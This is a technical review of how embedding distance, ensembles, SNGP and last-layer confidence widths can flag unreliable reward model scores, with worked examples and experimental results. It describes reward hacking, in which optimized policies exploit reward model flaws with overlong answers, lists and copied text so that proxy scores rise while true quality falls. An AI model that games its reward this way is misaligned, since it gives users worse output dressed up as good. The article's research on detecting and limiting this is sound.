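# Embedding distance and outlier scores as measures of reward model uncertainty

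## What a reward model computes and why its scores fail under optimization

A reward model is a language model modified to output a single number that scores how good a response is to a given prompt. Developers train it on human or AI preferences, then use its scores to train or steer a second language model that writes the responses. The scores are fairly reliable for responses similar to those the reward model was trained on, but they can be badly wrong for others, and the error can't be detected from the score alone.

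Developers can use embedding distance to guess, with little compute, which of a reward model's scores to doubt. To compute a score, a reward model first turns the prompt and response into a long vector, the embedding. If that vector lies far from the vectors of the training data, the score may be unreliable. It is hard to decide how to measure distance in a space of several thousand dimensions, and whether a large distance is a good reason to doubt the score. Both questions depend on how a reward model computes its scores and on what happens when developers train another model to increase them.

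### From preference pairs to a score

A reward model is trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt, each pair labeled with the response an annotator preferred. These labels are noisy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts typical agreement between human annotators at 60 to 75%.

The usual way to turn such labels into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

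σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Training adjusts the model's weights to minimize the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over all pairs, where y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one. The loss is large when the rejected response scores higher.

Only differences between scores enter this loss. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding any constant that depends only on the prompt leaves the fit unchanged. A score of 4 therefore means nothing on its own, and scores from two reward models can't be meaningfully compared until the constant is fixed. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed it by adding a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

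The architecture is simple. Developers usually start from the SFT model (supervised fine-tuned model), a language model that has already learned from example responses, and add a layer that outputs one number. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, write the result as two parts. An encoder, which is nearly the whole network, maps the prompt and response to an embedding e(x, y), usually the last layer's output at the final token. A reward head, which is just a vector of weights φ, maps the embedding to the score:

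r(x, y) = φ·e(x, y).

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) describes a reward model built on Google's Gemma-2B, in which the head has 2,048 weights and the encoder has about two billion. Substituting the linear form into the Bradley-Terry probability gives σ(φ·(e₁ − e₂)), where e₁ is the embedding of the preferred response and e₂ that of the rejected one. The preference data therefore affect the head only through the difference between the two embeddings.

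*RRC* (2026) divides mainstream reward models into "discriminative" models, which use a linear projection to produce a score, as above, and generative models, which write a judgement in text. The case for distance scores does not carry over directly to generative models, because they have no linear head that computes a score from a single vector.

### Optimizing against the score

The model that writes the responses is called the policy. There are two common ways to improve its responses with a reward model. Best-of-N selection does this without changing the policy's weights: the policy writes N responses to a prompt, and the user gets the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the policy's responses, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the policy's weights in many small steps to make high-scoring responses more probable.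 Developers usually also subtract a KL penalty from the reward, a term that grows as the policy's response probabilities move away from those of the SFT model.

Both procedures move responses away from the preference data. Annotators labelled a fixed collection of pairs, but both procedures favour any response that scores well, whether or not it is in that collection. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of answer length. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model learns that longer is better without limit, and optimization produces answers well past the length at which extra words stop helping. They had seen this in other experiments, where policies wrote very long answers when a short one was preferable.

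Eisenstein and colleagues measured several shifts of this kind. When they trained an assistant for helpfulness, the share of its answers in list format rose to roughly 50%. In the preference data, that share was about 8% for both preferred and rejected responses, so annotators had not favored lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in both length and the amount of text copied from the post. A summarizer trained for factual consistency instead wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. Producing responses that earn a high score through a flaw in the reward model is called reward hacking.

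### Overoptimization, measured with a second reward model

Measuring how much harm this does requires knowing the true quality of many responses at many stages of training, and human judgements in that quantity are expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a large "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized policies against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model. This design has since become the standard experiment in the field.

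The proxy reward kept climbing. The gold reward climbed, peaked and then fell, which is overoptimization. Gao and colleagues fitted curves to the gold reward in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one. (KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another; for best-of-N they computed it as log N − (N − 1)/N.) The curves were

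- best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

with α and β depending on the proxy's size and training data. The first is a parabola. It peaks at d = α/2β, and at d = α/β all the gains are gone and the policy is back where it started. The researchers chose this form from experiments with N up to 1,000 and then tested it at N = 60,000, where it still held. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold reward fell away more slowly.

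Noise in the proxy reward does not explain why the gold reward falls instead of leveling off, at least if the noise is independent of the gold reward and both are normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy reward partly selects for favorable noise, so the gold reward is lower than the proxy reward suggests. But Gao and colleagues show that under these conditions each extra point of proxy reward still adds Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)) points of gold reward on average, which is always positive and equals half a point when the variances are equal. The observed fall therefore needs another cause, or a different kind of noise. Their main candidate is that optimized responses fall outside the reward model's training distribution, where the relation between proxy and gold reward weakens. Distance scores rest on this hypothesis, but Gao and colleagues offered it as what they expected,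 and their experiments do not isolate it.

More preference data helps, but slowly. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, varying the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and trying best-of-N up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, the curve a + b√(log M) fit the highest gold reward reached at any N with an R² of 0.992. A curve in log M fit nearly as well (0.990), and a straight line in M fit badly (0.571). Repeating the improvement gained between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take about 150 million comparisons on the log M curve, or about 1.2 billion on the √(log M) curve. These extrapolations go too far beyond the data to rely on, but on either curve, collecting more labels looks like an impractical way to keep scores from failing under optimization.

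The KL penalty is the usual way to limit overoptimization, but it is crude. In Gao and colleagues' experiments it worked like early stopping. It kept the policy at a smaller KL divergence but did not increase the gold reward reached at that divergence, although they warn that this could depend on their settings. Coste and colleagues could eliminate overoptimization with the penalty alone, but only at a strength that noticeably hurt performance. One weakness is that the penalty measures the policy's distance from the SFT model rather than from the preference data, which often come from somewhere else. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe another in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*. For a single response, the penalty is proportional to the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under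 the SFT model. If the policy produces a poor response that it considers improbable, this term can be close to zero or even negative, which leaves a mistaken high reward almost unchanged.

The proxy-and-gold design cannot detect gaps between the gold model's scores and what people actually want, because the gold model is itself a reward model. Gao and colleagues also worry that different reward models may make correlated errors, in which case results from this setting may not transfer to real human labels. Eisenstein and colleagues encountered a similar problem. They judged their policies first with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, then with a separate language model not trained on those data, and found more reward hacking with the second judge. So an experiment whose gold model shares its training data with the proxy will probably underestimate reward hacking.

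### What ensembles measure and what they cost

One way to handle unreliable scores is to estimate how reliable each score is and lower the doubtful ones. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of methods, the most common way to do this is with an ensemble, which is a set of reward models trained on the same preferences with different random seeds. The models should agree on a score unless the data leave it undetermined, in which case each model's score depends on random details of its training. The spread between their scores therefore measures how undetermined the score is.

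Coste and colleagues trained ensembles of five reward models on labels from a gold model and tried three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The minimum and the variance-penalized mean removed overoptimization in best-of-N selection. Under PPO they reduced it, and adding a small KL penalty removed the rest. Eisenstein and colleagues, working with human preferences, found that ensembles beat single reward models but did not eliminate reward hacking.

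Ensembles need a lot of memory and compute. Banerjee and colleagues' 2-billion-parameter reward model takes up 9.34 GB on disk, so ten copies would need about 90 GB. During reinforcement learning, every member must also score every response. Zhang and colleagues consider this impractical for large models, particularly since the same memory could hold one larger and better reward model. Coste and colleagues argue instead that fine-tuning five copies of an existing model is "relatively inexpensive" compared with pretraining a bigger one. That is true of training, but it doesn't reduce the compute needed to run five models on every response.

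Some ensembles need less memory or compute. Zhai and colleagues gave each member its own LoRA adapter, a set of small trainable matrices added to a shared frozen model, often amounting to less than 1% of its parameters. This saves memory, but each member still has to process each response. The members also turned out too similar, so Zhai and colleagues had to add a term to the loss to make them differ. Banerjee and colleagues trained ten reward heads on one frozen encoder. The whole ensemble fits in the original 9.34 GB, has 20,480 trainable weights, and needs one forward pass. The heads' scores still varied widely. On each of four benchmark sets, the ten scores for a single response had an average variance above 4, or a standard deviation of about two points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a two-point lead corresponds to an 88% probability of being preferred. All ten heads take the same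 embedding as input, so any information about a response in the variation between their scores is already in the embedding and the heads' weights.

Besides requiring more compute, ensembles have the problem that their members can make the same errors. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, found only a weak correlation between an ensemble's disagreement and its actual error, and suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by pretraining five models from scratch with different seeds. The resulting ensembles were better, but all the members still rewarded the lists and the overlong summaries. They explain this by citing earlier work showing that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary but underestimate it far from the training data, which is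 where optimization takes the policy. They recommend methods that explicitly represent the shift away from the preference data. It's less clear that such methods would have flagged the lists. About one in twelve responses in the preference data was already a list, so an individual list may not be far from the training data, even if a policy that writes lists half the time is unusual.

A distance score needs no extra models or forward passes, because the reward model already computes the embedding. It needs only a reference set of stored embeddings, or a summary of them, typically from the preference data. The Mahalanobis distance is the distance from the mean of the reference set, measured in units of the set's spread in each direction. The nearest-neighbour distance is the distance to the k-th closest embedding in the set. The confidence width is large when a response's score depends on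 aspects of the reward head that the training data barely constrain. According to Zhang and colleagues, computing the confidence width takes on the order of the square of the embedding's length in operations per response. For an embedding of 2,048 numbers, that is about four million multiplications, while the forward pass of a 2-billion-parameter model takes roughly two billion per token.

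## Why distance from the training data should indicate an unreliable reward

Gao and colleagues suspected that a reward model's scores fail because optimized responses fall outside its training distribution. The simplest argument for this assumes only that rewards change gradually across the embedding space.

Suppose that moving one unit in that space changes the true reward r* by at most L* and the learned reward r̂ by at most L̂. (Mathematicians call such numbers Lipschitz constants.) Take a new response with embedding z and a reference response with embedding z₀. Between the two points, each reward can change by at most its constant times the distance, so the gap between the rewards can widen by at most the sum of the two changes:

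|r̂(z) − r*(z)| ≤ |r̂(z₀) − r*(z₀)| + (L* + L̂)·‖z − z₀‖

If the reward model is off by half a point at z₀ and both constants are 1, its error is at most 0.7 points at a distance of 0.1 from z₀ and at most 4.5 points at a distance of 2.

This is only a ceiling on the error. At a distance of 2, the error could be anything from zero to 4.5, and it would be zero at every distance if the true reward were linear in the embedding and training had found the right weights. The ceiling also can't be calculated in points. For a linear reward head, L̂ is the length of the weight vector φ, but L* depends on the true reward function, which is unknown, and preference labels don't reveal the error at z₀. The bound therefore shows only that, other things being equal, a more distant response has a higher ceiling.

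Optimized responses may come closer than ordinary ones to the ceiling on the reward model's error, because far from the data the reward model will overrate some responses and underrate others, and training a policy on its scores will favour the overrated ones. A small distance gives a low ceiling only where the error at the reference point is also low. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports a case in which training a policy more conservatively moved its responses closer to the centre of the reward model's training data but increased disagreement about them among the members of a reward model ensemble.

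### The Gaussian-process version

A Gaussian process turns the same intuition into a number. It is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at two points are more strongly correlated the closer the points are, commonly with correlation

k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ℓ²),

where ℓ is a length scale that sets how quickly the function can vary. Before any data, the variance of the reward is the same everywhere, say 1. After training, it is 1 − k'Vk, where k lists the correlations between z and each training point and V is a matrix fixed by the training data. Far from the data all the correlations approach zero, so the variance returns to 1. With a single noise-free training point the formula reduces to 1 − k², which gives 0.22 at half a length scale, 0.63 at one length scale and 0.98 at two. So the variance levels off, whereas the ceiling keeps rising. (A linear reward head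 has its own version of this variance, whose square root is the confidence width.)

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, used a worst-case argument to derive how a model should use an input's distance from the training data. If an adversary chooses the true labels wherever there are no training data, the model's best strategy is to trust its own prediction near the data and give every label the same probability far away, which means 50% for a preference pair. An ordinary reward model doesn't do this. Its score is linear in the embedding, so as two responses move apart along φ, the predicted preference approaches 100% no matter how far both are from anything an annotator saw. Most neural classifiers are likewise confident when an input is far from the decision boundary, even if it is also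 far from the data.

If the true reward were a draw from the Gaussian process, the variance would equal the average squared error. In practice the reward isn't such a draw, and Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. They took the inputs of 13 real tabular datasets and generated the outputs from known random functions, so that they could calculate how uncertain a model ought to be at each input. The estimates of all 17 methods they tested tracked the spread of functions compatible with the data better than they tracked the model's expected error, which also includes its own bias. None of the methods tracked the actual error on the function that had generated the data well. These methods measure how little the data determine an answer, but a model can be right by chance far from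 its data, or wrong close to it because of bias.

### What the embedding has to preserve

Both versions of the argument assume that the true reward is a function of the embedding, so that two responses with the same vector deserve the same reward. They also assume that the encoder keeps responses apart if their rewards differ. Suppose that a correct proof and a proof with one wrong sign deserve rewards three points apart, but their embeddings are only 0.01 apart. Then L* is at least 300, and the ceiling is too high to be useful even for close neighbours.

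Training can break the second premise. A model trained to tell preferred from rejected responses only needs to represent features that help it do so on the training pairs. If invented citations never determined which response was preferred, the encoder may stop distinguishing them from real ones, and a response full of invented sources will then get an embedding in the middle of the training data. Researchers call this feature collapse. No distance score computed from the embedding can correct it, because the embedding lacks the information needed to tell the responses apart.

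van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, show a vivid example. They trained a classifier on two clusters of points in a plane and then looked at where it sent the rest of the plane. The network had squashed everything onto a line, and a point from an empty region landed on top of one of the clusters. They also proved that in deep kernel learning, where a neural network feeds a Gaussian process, the training objective actively encourages collapse. Once the model fits the data, the objective can still improve by reducing the determinant of the covariance matrix, which the network does by making its feature vectors more alike.

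The Bradley-Terry loss has no determinant term, so that proof doesn't carry over to reward models. Their encoders also start from language models that have already learned to represent far more than preferences. Some evidence suggests that preference training improves the embedding on balance. *RewardUQ* compared uncertainty methods that read from a frozen encoder, and the methods did much better with an encoder from a reward model already trained on about 26 million preference pairs than with one from a generic language model. But *RewardUQ*'s ranking score increases with confident correct answers on a standard benchmark, and an encoder could do well there while discarding the features that a policy will later exploit.

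### Encoders that try to preserve distance

Some researchers try to prevent collapse by constraining the encoder h so that, for any two inputs,

L₁·‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂·‖x − x′‖

with L₁ above zero. The lower bound prevents different inputs from landing on the same point, and the upper bound prevents tiny changes in the input from causing large jumps.

Liu and colleagues get both bounds from residual connections, which transformers already have. A residual block outputs x + g(x), its input plus a correction. If g changes by at most α times the change in x, with α below 1, the distance between two outputs is between 1 − α and 1 + α times the distance between their inputs. They keep α small with spectral normalization. After each training step, they estimate the largest factor by which a layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector, and scale the matrix down if this factor exceeds a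 limit c. They combine this with a Gaussian-process output layer to get SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process).

The guarantee is weak in a deep network. With α = 0.5 and twelve blocks, distances could shrink to 0.02% of their original size or grow 130-fold. Van Amersfoort and colleagues set c to 3, the lowest value that didn't noticeably hurt accuracy. This allows α above 1, where distances have no guaranteed lower bound.

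The constraint nevertheless seems to help in experiments. Liu and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to sort chatbot requests into 150 categories, then tested whether its uncertainty could identify requests that belonged to none of them. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen outlier gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen ordinary input (0.5 is chance). The plain model scored 0.897. Spectral normalization alone raised this to 0.922, the Gaussian-process layer alone to 0.941, and both together (SNGP) to 0.969. SNGP took 17 milliseconds per example, compared with 84 for an ensemble of ten models.

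Van Amersfoort and colleagues found a much larger effect on images. They trained models to classify photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested whether the models could recognize pictures of house numbers as unfamiliar. One deep kernel method had an AUROC of 0.498 without the constraint and 0.959 with it. However, the unconstrained version also used an older architecture without residual connections, so the improvement can't all be attributed to spectral normalization. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) attributes most of the protection against collapse to the residual connections, which would favor reward models, since they are usually transformers and already have these connections. *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) argues that the constraint can itself cause a kind of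 collapse, because the less a function can vary, the more tightly its outputs cluster around their mean.

The cleanest test of spectral normalization is by Wizgall and colleagues, who added it to eight methods and compared it with strong weight decay, another way to constrain a network. For the four methods that estimate uncertainty from a single network's features, spectral normalization raised the rank correlation with expected error by 0.10 to 0.11, while weight decay raised it by at most half as much. Spectral normalization did not help ensembles. The gain grew with network depth, but the deepest networks tested had only four blocks, so the size of the gain in a large language model is unknown.

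It's also unclear which distance between texts an encoder should preserve. The theory assumes a good one. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), for example, assumes a metric under which any two inputs at a positive distance differ in meaning. But spectral normalization controls the Euclidean distance between a layer's inputs. A proof with one wrong sign can differ from the correct proof by a single token, so an encoder that preserved the distance between the texts would put them close together, while a good reward model should put them far apart.

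Another weakness of SNGP is that, to save computation, it approximates the Gaussian process with a fixed number of random features, which are cosines of random combinations of the embedding. Van Amersfoort and colleagues show that the approximate variance then shrinks as the training set grows, even in regions with no data. The uncertainty in an empty region was high with a thousand training points, but with a million it looked the same as in the middle of the data.

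### Detecting outliers is not the same as detecting errors

Most of these results measure how well an uncertainty score detects unfamiliar inputs, but for a reward model, what matters is how well it detects wrong rewards. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu et al., 2021) tested the equivalent for image classifiers. It gradually corrupted images, with noise and blur for example, and measured how well each method's uncertainty separated a classifier's wrong answers from its right ones.

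The methods that had done well at detecting outliers did badly at this. On corrupted versions of the animal and vehicle photographs, ensembles had an AUROC of 0.850 and SNGP 0.833. The entropy of an ordinary classifier's output probabilities, which takes almost no extra computation, reached 0.782. DDU, which combines spectral normalization with a density fitted to the embeddings and is closely related to the Mahalanobis distance, reached only 0.673. On simulated driving scenes with changing light and weather, it fell to 0.467, slightly worse than guessing. Strengthening the distance constraint didn't reliably help.

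Postels and colleagues conclude that SNGP was the only distance-based method to beat plain entropy consistently, although the two were nearly equal on the driving scenes in their own results (0.853 against 0.854). Their explanation is that SNGP derives its uncertainty from the prediction as well as the distance, whereas DDU uses only the input's position in feature space. An embedding encodes many things that have no bearing on whether the answer is right, and a pure distance score is sensitive to all of them. They advise against relying purely on feature-space distances when the uncertainty has to track errors. Their experiments used images, but the explanation does not depend on that.

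A method can also recognize one kind of unfamiliar input and miss another. Wizgall and colleagues trained models on white wines and used their uncertainty to pick out red ones. SNGP did this with an AUROC of 0.976. When they matched the red and white wines by distance from the training data, SNGP's AUROC fell to 0.547, while an ensemble's was 0.666. The matched wines were still easy to tell apart, since a classifier trained to separate them reached 0.954.

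### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) applied SNGP to a reward model in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*. They wanted to use a slow but more accurate judge, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, only when the fast reward model was unsure.

Their reward model compares two responses directly. It reads the prompt and both responses as one text, and the embedding at the last token represents the pair. They chose this design because single-response scores include an arbitrary constant, which can make ensemble members disagree for no good reason. The concern is fair, but Eisenstein and colleagues' penalty also addresses it. Because of this design, the study tests distance between pairs, not between individual responses.

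The encoder is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Xu and colleagues trained on 6,766 preference pairs, each in both orders. It produces an embedding h of 4,096 numbers, from which the output layer computes 4,096 random features ϕ(h) and a raw preference g(h). After training, one more pass over the data gives a matrix Σ that records how well the data cover each direction in feature space. The model then computes

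u = √(1 + 10·ϕ'Σϕ), and a final reward difference of g/u.

Far from the training data, u grows and pulls the preference towards 50%, as it should under the worst-case argument. Xu and colleagues applied spectral normalization only to a linear layer in the last transformer block. Every earlier block was unconstrained, so a distance-preserving encoder was not what kept different pairs apart in this model.

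The new output layer cost less than one percentage point of accuracy. The uncertainty u was higher on two outside benchmarks than on data like the training set, as it should be. Its rank correlation with being right was weak: Xu and colleagues give −0.21 on RewardBench and −0.23 on the harder RM-Bench, which pits correct content against appealing style. (Perfect correlation with a right-or-wrong outcome is impossible. At 87% accuracy, the most extreme possible value is about −0.58.)

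They then sent every pair whose u exceeded a threshold to the judge and compared this with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs. The table shows the accuracy in percent.

| Pairs judged, RewardBench | Uncertain pairs | Random pairs | Pairs judged, RM-Bench | Uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 87.3 | 87.3 | none | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| 1.9% | 88.0 | 87.2 | 2.0% | 68.7 | 68.5 |
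| 9.2% | 89.2 | 87.5 | 10.7% | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| 24.1% | 90.6 | 88.2 | 26.7% | 76.6 | 73.5 |
| 42.5% | 91.6 | 89.1 | 44.1% | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| all | 92.3 | 92.3 | all | 88.1 | 88.1 |

On RewardBench, judging the most uncertain 9.2% of pairs gave 38% of the improvement available from judging all of them. On RM-Bench, judging 10.7% of pairs gave only 18%, which is better than chance, but not by much. The uncertain pairs also took the judge longer, presumably because they were harder. Even so, uncertainty routing reached 89.2% on RewardBench in 245 seconds, while random routing took 541 seconds to reach 89.1%.

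The advantage did not hold in RewardBench's safety category, where random routing did better (91.6% against 90.0%) with 42.5% of all pairs judged. The reward model's mistakes there were evidently not on the pairs unlike its training data.

The study's main gap is that it compared its router only with random routing. A simpler router would send the judge the pairs with the smallest predicted reward difference, which needs no Gaussian process or matrix. Xu and colleagues argue that a small difference often reflects a real tie between the responses, which a judge can't resolve. That is plausible, but a reward model can also predict a small difference because it hasn't learned which response is better. Postels and colleagues' results are a reason to compare the two routers, because SNGP did well in their tests when its uncertainty took the prediction into account, and u leaves the prediction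 out.

Xu and colleagues also used the router in reinforcement learning. For each of 19,456 prompts, the policy wrote four responses, and the training algorithm credited each response with its average reward difference from the other three. The algorithm therefore needed only comparisons between pairs of responses, which came from the reward model or, for uncertain pairs, from the judge. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the policy trained without the judge won 28.1% of comparisons against an older GPT-4 model. The policy won 29.8% when the router sent 18.3% of pairs to the judge, and 28.5% when about the same number of pairs were chosen at random. The confidence intervals extend about two points either way, so these differences could be noise. Sending 6.4% of pairs to the judge at random gave 26.5%, lower than using no judge, and it's hard to see why a more accurate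 judge would make the policy worse. The study also didn't track a gold reward during training, so it doesn't show whether the router reduces overoptimization.

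## Computing a confidence width from the last layer

The router built by Xu, Lu and colleagues needed a special output layer to measure how well the training data covered a pair. An ordinary reward model with a linear head doesn't need one, because developers can compute a similar quantity, the confidence width, from the embeddings the finished model already produces. The formula comes from a bound on how wrong the reward head's weights can be, and its derivation shows which assumptions the width depends on.

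### Bounding the error of the reward head

First, freeze the encoder, so that every response has a fixed embedding e and only the head's weights φ remain to be learned. Assume too that the true reward is linear in this embedding, r* = φ*·e, for some unknown weights φ*. Each preference pair then supplies one difference vector z, the preferred response's embedding minus the rejected one's. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the annotator prefers that response with probability σ(φ*·z). This is logistic regression with z as the input. The estimate φ̂ minimizes

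Σ −log σ(φ·zᵢ) + (λ/2)‖φ‖²,

where the sum runs over the pairs and the λ term keeps weights small when the data don't determine them.

How far φ̂ can be from φ* depends on the direction. A weight error Δ changes the predicted lead in pair i by Δ·zᵢ. If that change is large for many pairs, the wrong weights predict many labels badly, and the fit rules them out. If it is zero for every pair, no label can reveal the error. The sum of the squared changes is Δ'(Σzᵢzᵢ')Δ, so a natural way to measure the size of an error is

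‖Δ‖_M = √(Δ'MΔ), with M = λI + Σ zᵢzᵢ'.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that, with high probability, ‖φ* − φ̂‖_M ≤ b for a suitable b. (The paper divides the sum in M by the number of pairs n, so λ = 1 in its formula corresponds to λ = n here.) The heads that satisfy this inequality form an ellipsoid around φ̂, which is narrow in directions that the difference vectors cover well and wide in the others.

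The last step turns an error in the weights into an error in the score. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality says that the dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. Applying it to M^(−1/2)e and M^(1/2)(φ* − φ̂), whose dot product is the error in the score, gives

|r* − r̂| = |e'(φ* − φ̂)| ≤ ‖φ* − φ̂‖_M · √(e'M⁻¹e) ≤ b√(e'M⁻¹e).

The square root is the confidence width. Some head on the surface of the ellipsoid reaches the bound exactly, so b times the width is the largest change that any head in the ellipsoid would make to this response's score.

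Suppose embeddings have two coordinates and the training data contain 100 difference vectors equal to (1, 0) and four equal to (0, 1). With λ = 1, M is diagonal with entries 101 and 5. A response with embedding (3, 0) has width √(9/101) = 0.30, and one with embedding (0, 3) has width √(9/5) = 1.34. The embeddings are equally long, but the second depends on a weight estimated from only four comparisons. Fifteen more comparisons of that kind would raise the entry from 5 to 20 and halve the width to 0.67.

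The width is measured from the origin, not from the centre of the training data. Doubling an embedding doubles its width, and an embedding of all zeros has width zero because every linear head gives it a score of zero. The labels don't appear in M, so if annotators had chosen at random in every pair, φ̂ would be useless but every width would be unchanged. Label noise can affect the bound only through b.

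### When the width catches an error

Replacing e in the formula with the difference between two responses' embeddings gives the uncertainty about the difference in their rewards. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) construct a case where this matters in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*. Each of N prompts has two responses, and the first is always better by the same amount. The difference vector is (1, 0) for all but one prompt, and (−½, √3/2) for the last.

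With 100 comparisons on prompts chosen at random from 1,000, the proof gives at least an 80% chance that annotators never see the odd prompt and always prefer the better response. The better response's true lead is 6.9 points on every prompt. The fitted head predicts a lead of 13.8 points on the ordinary prompts and −6.9 on the odd one, so it strongly favors the wrong response there. The width does distinguish the two cases, since with λ = 1 it is 0.10 for the ordinary prompts and 0.87 for the odd one.

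Zhu and colleagues show why a policy should take the width into account. In their example with four possible responses, choosing the one with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 points of true reward on average, no matter how many comparisons, n, the head has learned from. If the policy instead maximizes the estimated reward minus b times the width, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

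### The same number as a standard deviation

There is also a Bayesian derivation, which gives the width a more familiar meaning. Before seeing any data, suppose that each weight in the head follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/λ. The Laplace approximation replaces the distribution of φ after training with a normal distribution centred on φ̂. Its covariance is H⁻¹, where H is the curvature of the loss at φ̂:

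H = λI + Σ wᵢzᵢzᵢ', with wᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and pᵢ = σ(φ̂·zᵢ).

Since the score is linear in φ, its standard deviation is √(e'H⁻¹e). This is the confidence width with H in place of M.

The two matrices differ only in the weights wᵢ. A pair with no predicted lead gets a weight of 0.25, and one with a predicted lead of three points gets 0.045, because its label was nearly certain in advance and added little information. In the two-coordinate example, suppose the head predicts a three-point lead in each of the 100 pairs and no lead in the other four. Then H has entries 5.5 and 2, and the two widths become 1.28 and 2.12. The second response is still more uncertain, but by a factor of 1.7 instead of 4.5.

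Das and colleagues use H in their theory and M in their experiments. They show that, if λ is scaled to match, the width computed from H is at most √κ times the width computed from M, where κ is 1/(p(1 − p)) for the most lopsided pair the head could encounter. √κ is 2 if all leads are zero, 4.7 if they reach three points and 20 if they reach six, so the guarantee weakens quickly as scores spread out.

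They drop the weights to save computation. In active learning, where the developer repeatedly chooses new pairs to label, φ̂ keeps changing, and each change alters all the weights. *RewardUQ* drops them for the same reason. But a developer who wants to check the scores of a finished reward model has to compute H only once, and should probably keep the weights. Without them, the result underestimates the standard deviation. No weight exceeds 0.25, so in directions with plenty of data the true standard deviation is at least about twice as large.

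### What M should sum over

The best-known use of the width in training language models is AdvPO (adversarial policy optimization), the method of Zhang and colleagues. Its matrix is different. In *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, the final version of their 2024 paper, they sum over the single embeddings of both responses in each pair, e⁺ and e⁻:

M_D = λI + Σ (e⁺e⁺' + e⁻e⁻').

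Using single embeddings instead of difference vectors can make the head's uncertainty look far smaller than it is. Suppose we have 100 preference pairs. Both responses contain code in the 50 pairs on programming questions, and neither does in the other 50. Consider only one coordinate of the embedding, which is 1 if the response contains code and 0 otherwise. This coordinate is 1 in 100 of the single embeddings, so its entry in M_D is 101 and the width is 0.10. But it is 0 in every difference vector, so its entry in M is 1 and the width is 1.0.

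The second figure is correct because no annotator ever compared a response with code to one without, so only the starting values and the λ term determine the weight on this coordinate. AdvPO's matrix would still assign that weight a low uncertainty. If the weight happens to be positive, a policy can raise its score by adding code to every answer, even where code doesn't belong.

For any pair, e⁺e⁺' + e⁻e⁻' = ½(zz' + ss'), where z = e⁺ − e⁻ is the difference between the embeddings and s = e⁺ + e⁻ is their sum. AdvPO's matrix therefore counts the sums as information about the head, although comparisons provide information only about differences. With the same λ, AdvPO's width is at most √2 times the difference-vector width, but it can be smaller by any factor.

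Difference vectors can cause false alarms, though. If the coordinate records the language of the question instead of the presence of code, all responses to a prompt share its value, so comparisons again provide no information about its weight. But this uncertainty is harmless, because the unknown weight adds the same constant to the score of every response to the prompt and can't change which one scores highest.

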